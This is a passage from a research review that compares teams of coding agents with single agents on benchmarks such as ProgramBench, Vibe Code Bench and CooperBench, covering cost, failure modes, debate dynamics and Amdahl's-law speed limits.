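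| Base model | Single agent | Team's gain | Gain from the instruction | Extra cost of the team | Extra cost of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | 275% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | 291% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | 176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction achieved about three-quarters of the team's average gain at a much lower cost. But four tasks (atlas, gittype, skeema and broot) account for 85% of the instruction's total gain, and its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the team. Atlas is also the task on which the team gained most.

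The instruction barely helped the two newer models. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent scored 88% on atlas without it, and a team scored only two points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may already check its work about as much as these tasks need.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents help less as models improve, but their results are mixed. On the ten randomly sampled tasks, the median gain from using a team rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the other six tasks, which include atlas, the average gain fell from 15.0 to 2.9. The GPT-6.1 Sol average is also low because of quinn, a networking library, where one subagent's module made every client call wait 30 seconds and the team scored 28 points below the single agent. Newer models seem to have fixed the early stopping that hurt some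 tasks, but teams still helped on other hard tasks, possibly more than before.

A small experiment on NL2Repo also points to feedback as the cause. Lyu and colleagues had agents build the library sqlparse with and without some of the hidden tests in their folder. Without the tests, single agents averaged 71.5% and teams 82.0%. When the agents could run 93 of the 461 tests, the single agent scored 86.7% on the remaining tests, and two teams scored 86.1% and 87.0%.

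### What happened when nobody could stop

If early stopping fully explained the team's advantage, that advantage should vanish when both setups have to keep working. Lyu and colleagues tested this on three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. Each time an agent stopped, it received a message with the time left and a request to continue. Single agents could work for up to 20 hours and teams usually for four. Teams also received instructions to use up to 20 subagents aggressively and give each a separate module.

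The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column compares the scores when both setups had spent the same amount.

| Task | Single agent | Team | Single agent and team at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 75.2% after 20 hours, $260 | 91.5% after 8.5 hours, $1,201 | 75.2% and 84.0% at $260 |
| lightningcss | 77.1% after 18 hours, $435 | 77.7% after 4 hours, $269 | 75.8% and 77.7% at $269 |
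| solar | 66.4% after 8 hours, $128 | 46.0% after 4 hours, $73 | 56.4% and 45.7% at $48 |

On delta, the single agent led until each setup had spent about $100, and the team led from about $150 onward. Single agents improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. On delta, for example, the single agent gained half a point between hours 12 and 20. These budgets far exceed ordinary use, where a single agent stops after spending about $6.

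GPT-6.1 Sol showed the same pattern at equal cost. The team ended 10.3 points higher on delta, 1.4 higher on lightningcss and 6.7 lower on solar. Only the two differences on delta are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Lyu and colleagues chose delta because it had shown the largest gain from a team in earlier tests, so the gap is probably larger there than on a typical task.

With Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the team ended ahead of the single agent on both delta and solar, at roughly twice the cost. The poor result on solar may therefore be specific to the GPT models or to Codex.

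### Fresh context

The single agent may have progressed slowly in the later hours because its conversation had become too long. A subagent starts with an empty history, but the single agent carried many hours of old work and kept making small changes to the same code. To test this, Lyu and colleagues took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and continued from it in two ways, each with one agent working alone. One agent resumed the old conversation, using Codex's automatic summaries to keep it within limits. The other started with an empty conversation and cleared it every three hours.

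In all six comparisons (three tasks with each of two models), the fresh agent made faster progress in the first hour, though its lead with GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.3 to 0.7 points. The two agents usually ended close together, except on delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. There, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and was no further along six hours later. The fresh agents read the manual, tried other options and fixed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

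On that task, single agents that cleared their conversation scored about as well as a team. After $153 of total spending, two single agents with fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, while a team had reached 90.1% and a single agent that kept its conversation had reached 82.5%. But with GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, every single-agent approach stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team at equal cost, so something other than context length must have limited its single-agent scores.

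### Modular code

The most obvious remaining difference was in how the code was organized. On the delta task, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files with shorter and simpler functions. The team's code was closer in structure to the original program, and delta was the only one of the three tasks on which the team finished clearly ahead. Separate files may make it easier to change one feature without rereading or breaking the others.

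This is the weakest of the three explanations, since Lyu and colleagues only observed it. On lightningcss, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent also put its code in one file, but its final score matched the team's. In a related test on delta, Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent the team's long instruction about splitting the work into modules, but no subagents. After four hours it averaged 57.6%, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for the team. The instruction therefore explains at most about a quarter of the team's lead.

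Modular code also has a drawback, because the modules have to work together. On solar, the lead agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It missed the error because all 27 of its own tests used one-line programs. When agents rebuilt the programming language Lua, the lead agent assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a different subagent. The finished interpreter failed 69 tests that the single agent's version passed, because two of the libraries needed access to the core's call stack and the lead agent had not assigned that work.

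### Paying for planners instead of programmers

If much of a team's value lies in exploring the reference program, a developer should spend money on exploration rather than on extra programming agents. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, using all 200 ProgramBench tasks, with three runs per setup for the GPT-5.6 models. They built a simple harness with a lead agent and about four or five subagents, and told the lead to delegate only planning, only programming, only testing, or all three.

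Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Delegating only the planning gave the same score as delegating all three stages, at half the cost. The planners ran the reference program in parallel, covering different commands and special cases, before the lead agent wrote any code. Delegating the programming helped most on another benchmark, Commit0, where the agent receives the file layout and unfinished functions and so has less to discover.

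Cheaper models could also work as planners. A Sol lead agent with Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. A team with sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of the all-Sol team and cost 70% less. With Luna programmers, however, the team scored lower than a single Sol agent. This may help explain why cheap subagents didn't help in Codex, where the lead agent decided how to use them. Letting agents message each other while they worked did not raise the score either.

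Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. This may be because of the harnesses. The single agent in the simple harness made only about 20 tool calls per task at medium reasoning effort, so it may have stopped early even on easy programs. Codex agents ran at a higher effort for 40 minutes on average, probably long enough to finish most easy tasks. Samway and colleagues also did not give the single agent the team's budget, so their gains include the effect of extra compute.

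The benefit also depended on the model. With a minimal prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 almost never delegated, and its team scored the same as the single agent. When the prompt pushed it to delegate, the team gained 4 to 6 points at 1.7 to 2.0 times the cost. Teams of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but they cost twice as much as one agent and scored no higher.

### The price of a point on web apps

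Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares paying for a team of agents with paying for more reasoning effort or a better model. It tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 web applications from Vibe Code Bench, in which an agent builds a complete application from a product description. Browser agents then test the application by clicking through it, and the score is the share of tests it passes. Each model worked alone and as the lead of a team with up to five subagents at a time, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. Each of the eight setups ran once.

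| Base model and effort | Setup | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 27 min |
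| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 75 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174 min |

Only one of the four teams scored significantly higher than a single agent with the same model and effort. That team, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, scored 7.3 points higher (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4, p = 0.005), a difference that would remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons. The other three differences ranged from −0.3 to +3.4 points and could easily be due to chance.

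Dividing the extra cost per app by the points gained gives a cost per point, which can be used to compare teams with the alternatives.

| Change | Extra cost per app | Points gained | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium: switch to Claude Opus 5.5, medium | $2.86 | 13.9 | $0.21 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium: use a team | $1.85 | 7.3 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium: raise effort to maximum | $3.60 | 11.4 | $0.32 |
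| GPT-6 Sol, maximum: use a team | $3.72 | 1.4 | $2.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum: use a team | about $98 | 3.4 | about $29 |

For a developer starting with GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, all three upgrades cost about the same per point. The order of the first three rows is uncertain, because the interval on the team's gain alone would put its cost per point anywhere between $0.15 and $0.80. The team adds the least to the cost per app and doesn't take longer, so it could be the best choice on a small budget. But a single Opus agent would score 6.6 points higher than the team for another dollar per app. A single Opus agent at medium effort also matched GPT-6 Sol's maximum-effort team at less than half the cost.

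Teams were much less cost-effective when the single agent was strong. At medium effort, the Opus team cost more than twice as much as one agent and scored 0.3 points lower, so it has no cost per point gained. The figure of $29 per point at maximum effort is a rough estimate because the true gain might be zero.

Most of the extra cost came from cached input, because each subagent rereads its own copy of the product description and its notes on every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per app and its lead agent read 17 million, compared with 55 million for a single agent. Opus's team was also no faster than a single agent, because its lead agent usually worked out how the parts would fit together and then sent out groups of builders and testers one after another, whereas GPT-6 Sol's lead agent split the application among parallel subagents within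 the first few minutes.

### Designer, developer and tester

The lead agents in these experiments chose how to divide the work. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), Zeng, Li and colleagues instead fixed the division in advance and built every design on the same SWE-agent harness, so that differences in tools could not explain the results. Their benchmark, E2EDevBench, has 50 recent Python projects that average about 2,000 lines.

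The experiment compared three designs. In the first, a single agent wrote the code and its tests in a loop. In the second, a developer agent wrote all the code without testing it, and then a tester agent with a fresh history wrote tests and fixed what failed. The third added a designer agent that wrote a plan before the developer started. The score was the share of requirements that a language model marked as implemented in all three of its reviews. The model's judgments matched those of human experts 76% to 84% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

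| Design | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cost per project | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 43.0% | $6.48 | 48.5% | $6.67 |
| Developer and tester | 53.5% | $7.05 | 45.5% | $6.22 |
| Designer, developer and tester | 32.8% | $4.85 | 22.6% | $5.86 |

The developer and tester agents together cost about the same as the single agent, so the budgets are close to equal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pair scored 10.5 points higher for 57 cents more per project, or about 5 cents a point. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair scored three points lower, which weakens any general claim about the design.

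Zeng and colleagues attribute the single Pro agent's weaker result to constant switching between coding and testing. It wrote its first test after about 12 steps, compared with about 28 for the pair, then got caught up in fixing small errors and neglected other requirements. Similarly, in the long Codex runs, an agent with a full history kept reworking the same code. The explanation fits Flash less well, because the single Flash agent did better than the pair. That agent took twice as many steps as the single Pro agent, which may have given it time to return to what it had missed.

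Adding a designer to the developer and tester lowered the score by about 21 to 23 points with both models. Zeng and colleagues think the developer relied on the plan more than on the original requirements, so any mistake in the plan carried over into the code. Planning was the most valuable task to delegate on ProgramBench, but the planners there ran the reference program and gathered information the lead agent didn't yet have. The designer in E2EDevBench had only the requirements document, which the developer could also read.

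## Analyses of failed team runs and formal models of coordination

In E2EDevBench, a mistake in the designer's plan could carry over into the developer's code. Several research groups have read the logs of failed team runs to see how such errors arise. Others have worked out mathematically when a team can outperform a single agent.

### Fourteen ways for a run to fail

Much of the later research on team failures builds on the catalog of failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 runs of seven open-source multi-agent systems. ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent write or repair software, and HyperAgent worked on SWE-bench Lite issues. The other four systems solve math problems or do general tasks with apps and websites. Most of the base models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which HyperAgent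 used, is from early 2025.

Human annotators built the catalog by reading 150 runs and grouping the errors they saw. They measured how well they agreed with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88. A language model then labeled the full set of runs, and its agreement with the humans was 0.77.

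The table gives each failure mode's share of all the failures found. One run can contain several.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
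| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.9% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checks little or nothing | 8.2% |
| | Ends the run too early | 6.2% |

Each cause's share of failures depends somewhat on which runs the count includes. In a subset of 210 runs, system design problems made up 41.8% of failures and misalignment between agents made up 36.9%.

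Only three of the failure modes clearly require a second agent: disobeying a role, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. Together they account for about 4% of the failures. A single agent can also repeat itself, drift from the task or approve a bad result. Cemri and colleagues did not label single-agent runs for comparison, so the catalog does not show how many of the failures came from using a team.

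Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how developers organize a system, so a better base model alone would not prevent them. To test this, they changed ChatDev but kept the same model. The original version completed 25.0% of the programming tasks. Clearer role instructions raised the score by 9.4 points, and checking the finished program against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points, though the better version still failed about 60% of the tasks. These gains correspond to three and five more tasks out of 32, too few for a paired test to rule out chance.

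A newer catalog, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers teams whose members have private information and separate workspaces. Three of the older failure modes, repeating steps, losing history and restarting the conversation, don't arise there because they require a shared process. They make up about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. Other modes persist, such as a lead agent delegating work but never using the result. Some are new, such as a lead agent never discovering what another agent can do. The kinds of failure therefore depend partly on the team's design, and shares measured on ChatDev may not apply to a team of Codex or Claude Code subagents.

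### Two agents on one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a pair of agents with a single agent on the same work. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task is to add two features to the same version of a library. Each agent in the pair adds one feature, while the single agent adds both.

The researchers wrote the features to be compatible but likely to collide. For example, one agent might make images editable in the code that saves them, while the other adds a backup function to the same code. For every group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so success is always possible. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict.

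A run proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the library, for up to 100 actions.
2. The agents can send each other messages at any time, but neither can see the other's code.
3. When both have finished, a program merges their changes. A small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation.
4. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

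Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The average drop across all five models tested was smaller, at 30%, because the two weakest models also did badly alone. The gap between pairs and single agents was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Khatua and colleagues also tested larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, as in the main experiment, some of that decline would happen even without coordination problems. Assuming features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate with two implies that each succeeds about 83% of the time, so three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed rates are 10 and 17 points lower, so larger groups probably had more trouble coordinating.

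Removing the messaging tool did not significantly change the pairs' success rate, although agents with the tool spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages did reduce merge conflicts. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents often agreed on which lines each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one run, two agents divided the lines but still failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

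The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause.

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent announced its changes, but its partner worked as if they did not exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not make a change it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | An agent left a question unanswered or did not share key information | 26% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about the study, describes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section header together with the first agent's code would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code, and overwrote the first agent's work. Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, thinks that models need training in collaboration and that better prompts won't be enough.

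CooperBench is strong evidence that two agents of that generation worked poorly without supervision, since the pair had up to 200 actions between them and still did worse. But the design leaves out most of what helps a team in practice. Neither agent could run the merged code, and no lead agent or reviewer looked at both changes. One round of testing after the merge might have exposed many of these failures. The tasks were also chosen to produce conflicts, whereas a lead agent would normally try to assign parts that don't overlap.

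Newer models had fewer merge problems in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. With 80 agents, groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them, and many of the pull requests conflicted with one another. Groups running Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

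The finished games were poor with every model, even when the merge rate was high. Anthropic also varied how the groups were organized, but assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The experiment had no single-agent baseline.

### When messages can add information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves the earlier point that agents with the same evidence can't gain information by talking to each other. Like Tran and Kiela's argument, the proof uses the data processing inequality.

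Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the evidence that every agent receives, and $X_1,\dots,X_K$ the private evidence of each of the $K$ agents. Let $H$ be the transcript of all their messages. The mutual information $I(Y;H\mid X_{\text{shared}})$ measures how much the transcript reveals about the answer to someone who already has the shared evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Each agent writes its messages using only its own evidence, the shared evidence, earlier messages and chance. The transcript therefore contains nothing about the answer that was not in the agents' evidence.
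2. Processing evidence can't add information to it, so
$$I(Y;H\mid X_{\text{shared}})\le I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K\mid X_{\text{shared}})$$
3. If the private evidence adds nothing to the shared evidence, the right side is zero, so the left side is zero too. An ideal reader would do equally well with or without the transcript.

The proof assumes ideal readers, but real models often answer better after more reasoning about the same evidence. Debate is one way to do that reasoning, so the proof does not show that debate is worse than separate attempts with the same amount of compute. It also assumes that agents get no outside feedback, but running a test, for example, produces new information.

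Agents' private evidence may also be useful only when combined. Suppose three agents each see one fair coin toss and the team must decide whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of the tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. A team can therefore be reduced to guessing if one member doesn't share its evidence.

Agents often leave out evidence that only they hold. In PACE's divided-evidence experiment, every agent mentioned all of its private evidence on only 6% of questions. Debate scored 18.2%, lower than the 24.8% for a control that used messages from unrelated questions.

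Anthropic ran a similar test with its own models. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, with the facts favoring the better one spread among the agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Stronger models therefore seem better at pooling what they know, but a single agent with all the facts did better than any group, choosing correctly almost every time.

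### When debate lowers accuracy

In a debate, wrong agents may learn from correct ones, but correct agents may also be talked out of their answers. PACE models this with two rates. Let $a$ be the chance that a wrong agent becomes correct in one round, and $b$ the chance that a correct agent becomes wrong. If a share $p$ of the agents are correct before the round, the change in that share is

$$(1-p)\,a-p\,b$$

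The first term is the share of agents that the round corrects, and the second is the share it misleads. They balance when

$$p^*=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Another round of debate lowers accuracy when the share of agents already correct is above a threshold. For example, if a round corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of correct ones, the threshold is $0.30/(0.30+0.10)=75\%$.

| Correct before the round | Corrected | Misled | Correct after the round |
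|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 points | 6 points | 66% |
| 75% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 90% | 3 points | 9 points | 84% |

With further rounds, accuracy approaches 75%, whether it starts above or below that level. In this example, debate corrects wrong agents at three times the rate at which it misleads correct ones, but it still lowers the accuracy of a group that starts at 90%, because that group has few wrong agents to correct.

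For debate to help, $a/b$ must exceed $p/(1-p)$. This minimum ratio is 2.3 when agents are right 70% of the time and 32 when they are right 97% of the time. The formula helps explain Kim and colleagues' finding that teams rarely help a model that already does well alone. But it doesn't support a fixed threshold of 45%, because the threshold depends on how often agents persuade each other in each direction.

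The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same however many agents agree, but real agents seem to follow the majority. When all five agents in the divided-evidence experiment had chosen the same wrong answer, each changed its answer 4.4% of the time in the debate and 63% of the time with unrelated messages. On MMLU-Pro exam questions, debate ended with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Unanimity after a debate is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than unanimity among separate attempts.

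An outside check can raise the threshold. Suppose the agents can test every proposed change of answer, and the test accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. In the example above, $a$ falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and $b$ from 0.10 to 0.01, so the threshold rises from 75% to about 96%. A group that starts at 90% improves to 91.8% in one round. If the test instead accepts half of the bad changes, $b$ is 0.05, the threshold is 84%, and the same group falls to 88.2%. This group breaks even if the test accepts 30% of the bad changes.

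On SWE-bench, a reviewer agent that asks for unnecessary changes can turn a correct patch into an incorrect one. The editor in iCAT-AGENT similarly broke a correct patch by continuing to work after it had fixed the issue about renamed models. The repository's existing tests catch only some of these bad changes.

### How much faster a team can work

The third account, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026), concerns speed. It compares teams of agents with groups of computers that share a job, and applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for the limit on how much faster a job can run on several processors.

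Suppose a job takes a single agent one unit of time, and a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel. (This $p$ is unrelated to the accuracy in the previous formula.) The remaining $1-p$ has to happen in order and takes the same time however many agents there are. With $s$ agents, the parallel part takes $p/s$, so the speedup is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

As $s$ grows, $p/s$ shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches $1/(1-p)$. If half of the work is sequential, the limit is $1/0.5=2$, so no team can be more than twice as fast as a single agent. A job that takes one agent an hour would still take at least 30 minutes with any number of agents.

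| Share of work that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 5 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times as fast | 3.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

These figures are upper limits that assume coordination adds no overhead. To see how close real teams come to them, Mieczkowski and colleagues gave one to five agents three coding projects, such as writing a library of math functions. Each project had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain and 10 were independent. In the most sequential version, 16 depended on each other. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

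Teams were faster on the parallel projects than on the mixed ones and gained almost no speed on the sequential ones, as the law predicts. Even on the parallel projects, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams fell short of the limit. Teams were especially wasteful on the sequential projects, where those with subtasks assigned in advance used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast.

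Letting the agents choose their own subtasks made the results worse:

| | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents choose subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests during a run | 4 | 19 |

The self-organizing teams were typically slower than a single agent. Their agents edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's finished work, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. They also sent more messages, and the number grew with team size. If every agent talks to every other, $n$ agents have $n(n-1)/2$ channels, which is 10 for a team of five and 3,160 for a team of 80. Routing all messages through one lead agent reduces this to $n-1$.

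The one disadvantage of fixed assignments was that every agent had to wait for the slowest. The delay was small, with a median of 2.64 seconds per round, compared with 1.42 seconds for the self-organizing teams.

These results are more relevant to building whole programs than to SWE-bench. The researchers knew in advance which subtasks depended on each other, whereas an agent in a real repository has to discover these dependencies as it works. Amdahl's law limits only speed, which SWE-bench does not score, so a team that takes as long as a single agent could still produce better patches.

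Suppose a single agent takes 60 turns to resolve an issue. Twenty are searches that subagents could run in parallel, and the other 40 are spent reproducing the bug, editing and testing, which must be done in order. Then $p$ is one third, and by the law no team can be more than 1.5 times as fast. At 10 seconds a turn, the run would shorten from 10 minutes to just under 7 at best.

### Which conditions issue repair meets

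PACE's three conditions for a gain from communication are divided information, an outside check and different mistakes. Amdahl's law adds a possible speedup when much of the work can run in parallel. Issue repair only partly meets each of these conditions.

**Divided information** is rare on SWE-bench, because every agent can read the same issue and repository. Subagents that search different parts of a large repository learn different things, but they have to report what matters, and the experiments on divided evidence show that agents often fail to do this. Agents also can't get a detail from each other that none of them has, such as a function name that appears only in the hidden tests.

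**An outside check** is the condition that issue repair meets best, because agents can run code. In the catalog of Cemri and colleagues, missing or incorrect checks account for 17% of failures, which suggests room for better testing. However, agents can't see the hidden tests, and the tests they write can share their misreadings of the issue. In a PACE experiment on 80 Python problems, agents had different parts of the evidence and could verify their code. Debate scored 8.7 points higher than the control with unrelated messages, but the interval runs from −1.3 to +18.8 points, so the gain is not established. A single agent can also run such checks, as the self-checking agents on ProgramBench did.

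Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) note in *The New Science of Managing Agents* that agents on the same or similar models tend to make the same errors, so a team of them has less independent judgment than a team of people. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its game experiment, where 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their code branch the same name.

Statistics provides a rough way to measure the effect. If the errors of $K$ agents have an average correlation $\rho$, averaging their judgments is about as reliable as averaging

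$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7 independent agents. Using different models can lower the correlation, but the benefit may be small. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between their correct answers fell by 0.175, but a vote among them improved by only 0.3 points.

Developers can also push identical agents toward different ideas. Lattimer and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 research-level math problems. Independent agents solved eight (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a team with a phased organization solved 18 (78%). Ordinary teams tended to settle on one idea early, so the phased system made agents explore alternative approaches, then had a team check each promising answer. This is the best evidence here that organization matters, but exploring more may also use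 more compute.

The best organization also varies by task. On ProgramLab, another of their benchmarks, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams, and the better arrangement for a task scored up to 13 points higher. On SWE-bench, best-of-*k* can supply different attempts without the agents communicating.

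## Experiments that change the base model or the harness

The experiments so far mostly change the number of agents or how they are organized. Replacing the base model or the harness may raise the score more than using a team would, and a better model may also change how much a team adds. Several experiments vary one of these factors and keep the rest the same.

### The same teams on older and newer models

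Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 15 datasets, including code generation, small software projects, math, travel planning and financial analysis. HumanEval and MBPP, two of the datasets, consist of short Python functions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. The researchers conclude that the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve. Their main evidence is a comparison of the gains that the teams' developers published for ChatGPT with the gains that the researchers measured with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash.

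| Team and benchmark | ChatGPT, single agent and team | Gain | Gemini 2.0 Flash, single agent and team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% and 87.7% | 20.7 | 90.2% and 93.2% | 3.0 |
| SelfCol, MBPP | 52.2% and 68.2% | 16.0 | 79.6% and 80.8% | 1.2 |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77% and 85% | 8 | 93.8% and 94.6% | 0.8 |

Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because a stronger single agent leaves fewer problems for a team to fix. But that does not explain all of it, because the team's gain on MBPP equals a third of the problems that ChatGPT failed alone and only 6% of those that Gemini failed alone.

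A more serious problem with the comparison is that the teams were not the same. Gao and colleagues could not reproduce SelfCol's published gain, so they rewrote its prompts and dropped one of its three agents. In their detailed results, the Gemini scores in the MetaGPT row match SelfCol's almost exactly, and no MetaGPT run with Gemini appears. The debate team stayed the same, but when Gao and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, it gained only 0.4 points on GSM8K, compared with the published 8, so nearly all of the gain had disappeared before they switched to a newer model.

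Their detailed results are a fairer test because one research group ran every setup. The table shows the team's gain over the single agent in percentage points, calculated from their counts of solved problems. DS-1000 covers data-science code, BigCodeBench covers more practical programming, and AIME is a hard high-school math competition.

| Team and benchmark | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
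|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCol, DS-1000 | +11.7 | −3.1 | +9.5 | −0.6 |
| SelfCol, HumanEval | +34.8 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| SelfCol, MBPP | −5.6 | 0.0 | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| SelfCol, BigCodeBench | none given | −2.7 | −11.3 | −1.4 |
| Debate, AIME | +1.7 | +5.0 | +5.0 | +13.3 |

On the coding benchmarks, large differences between the team and the single agent mostly disappeared with the newer model, including on BigCodeBench, where the team had been far behind. This suggests that the choice between them matters less for short coding problems once the model can solve most of them. On AIME, by contrast, the debate team's gain rose from 5.0 to 13.3 points between the two Gemini Flash models, then fell to 3.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 53 of the 60 problems alone. Teams may therefore help most on problems that a model sometimes solves, and less on those that are far too hard or too easy for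 it.

On the five coding benchmarks for which Gao and colleagues published token counts, the teams used 4 to 15 times as many input tokens as the single agent and 2 to 9 times as many output tokens. Their test closest to software engineering used 30 small programs, such as Sudoku and chess. A single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro built 24 of them correctly, while ChatDev built 10 and MetaGPT 11. But the team results came from logs that Cemri and colleagues had collected earlier, some of them from runs on GPT-4o, so the test compares a single agent on a newer model with teams on older ones.

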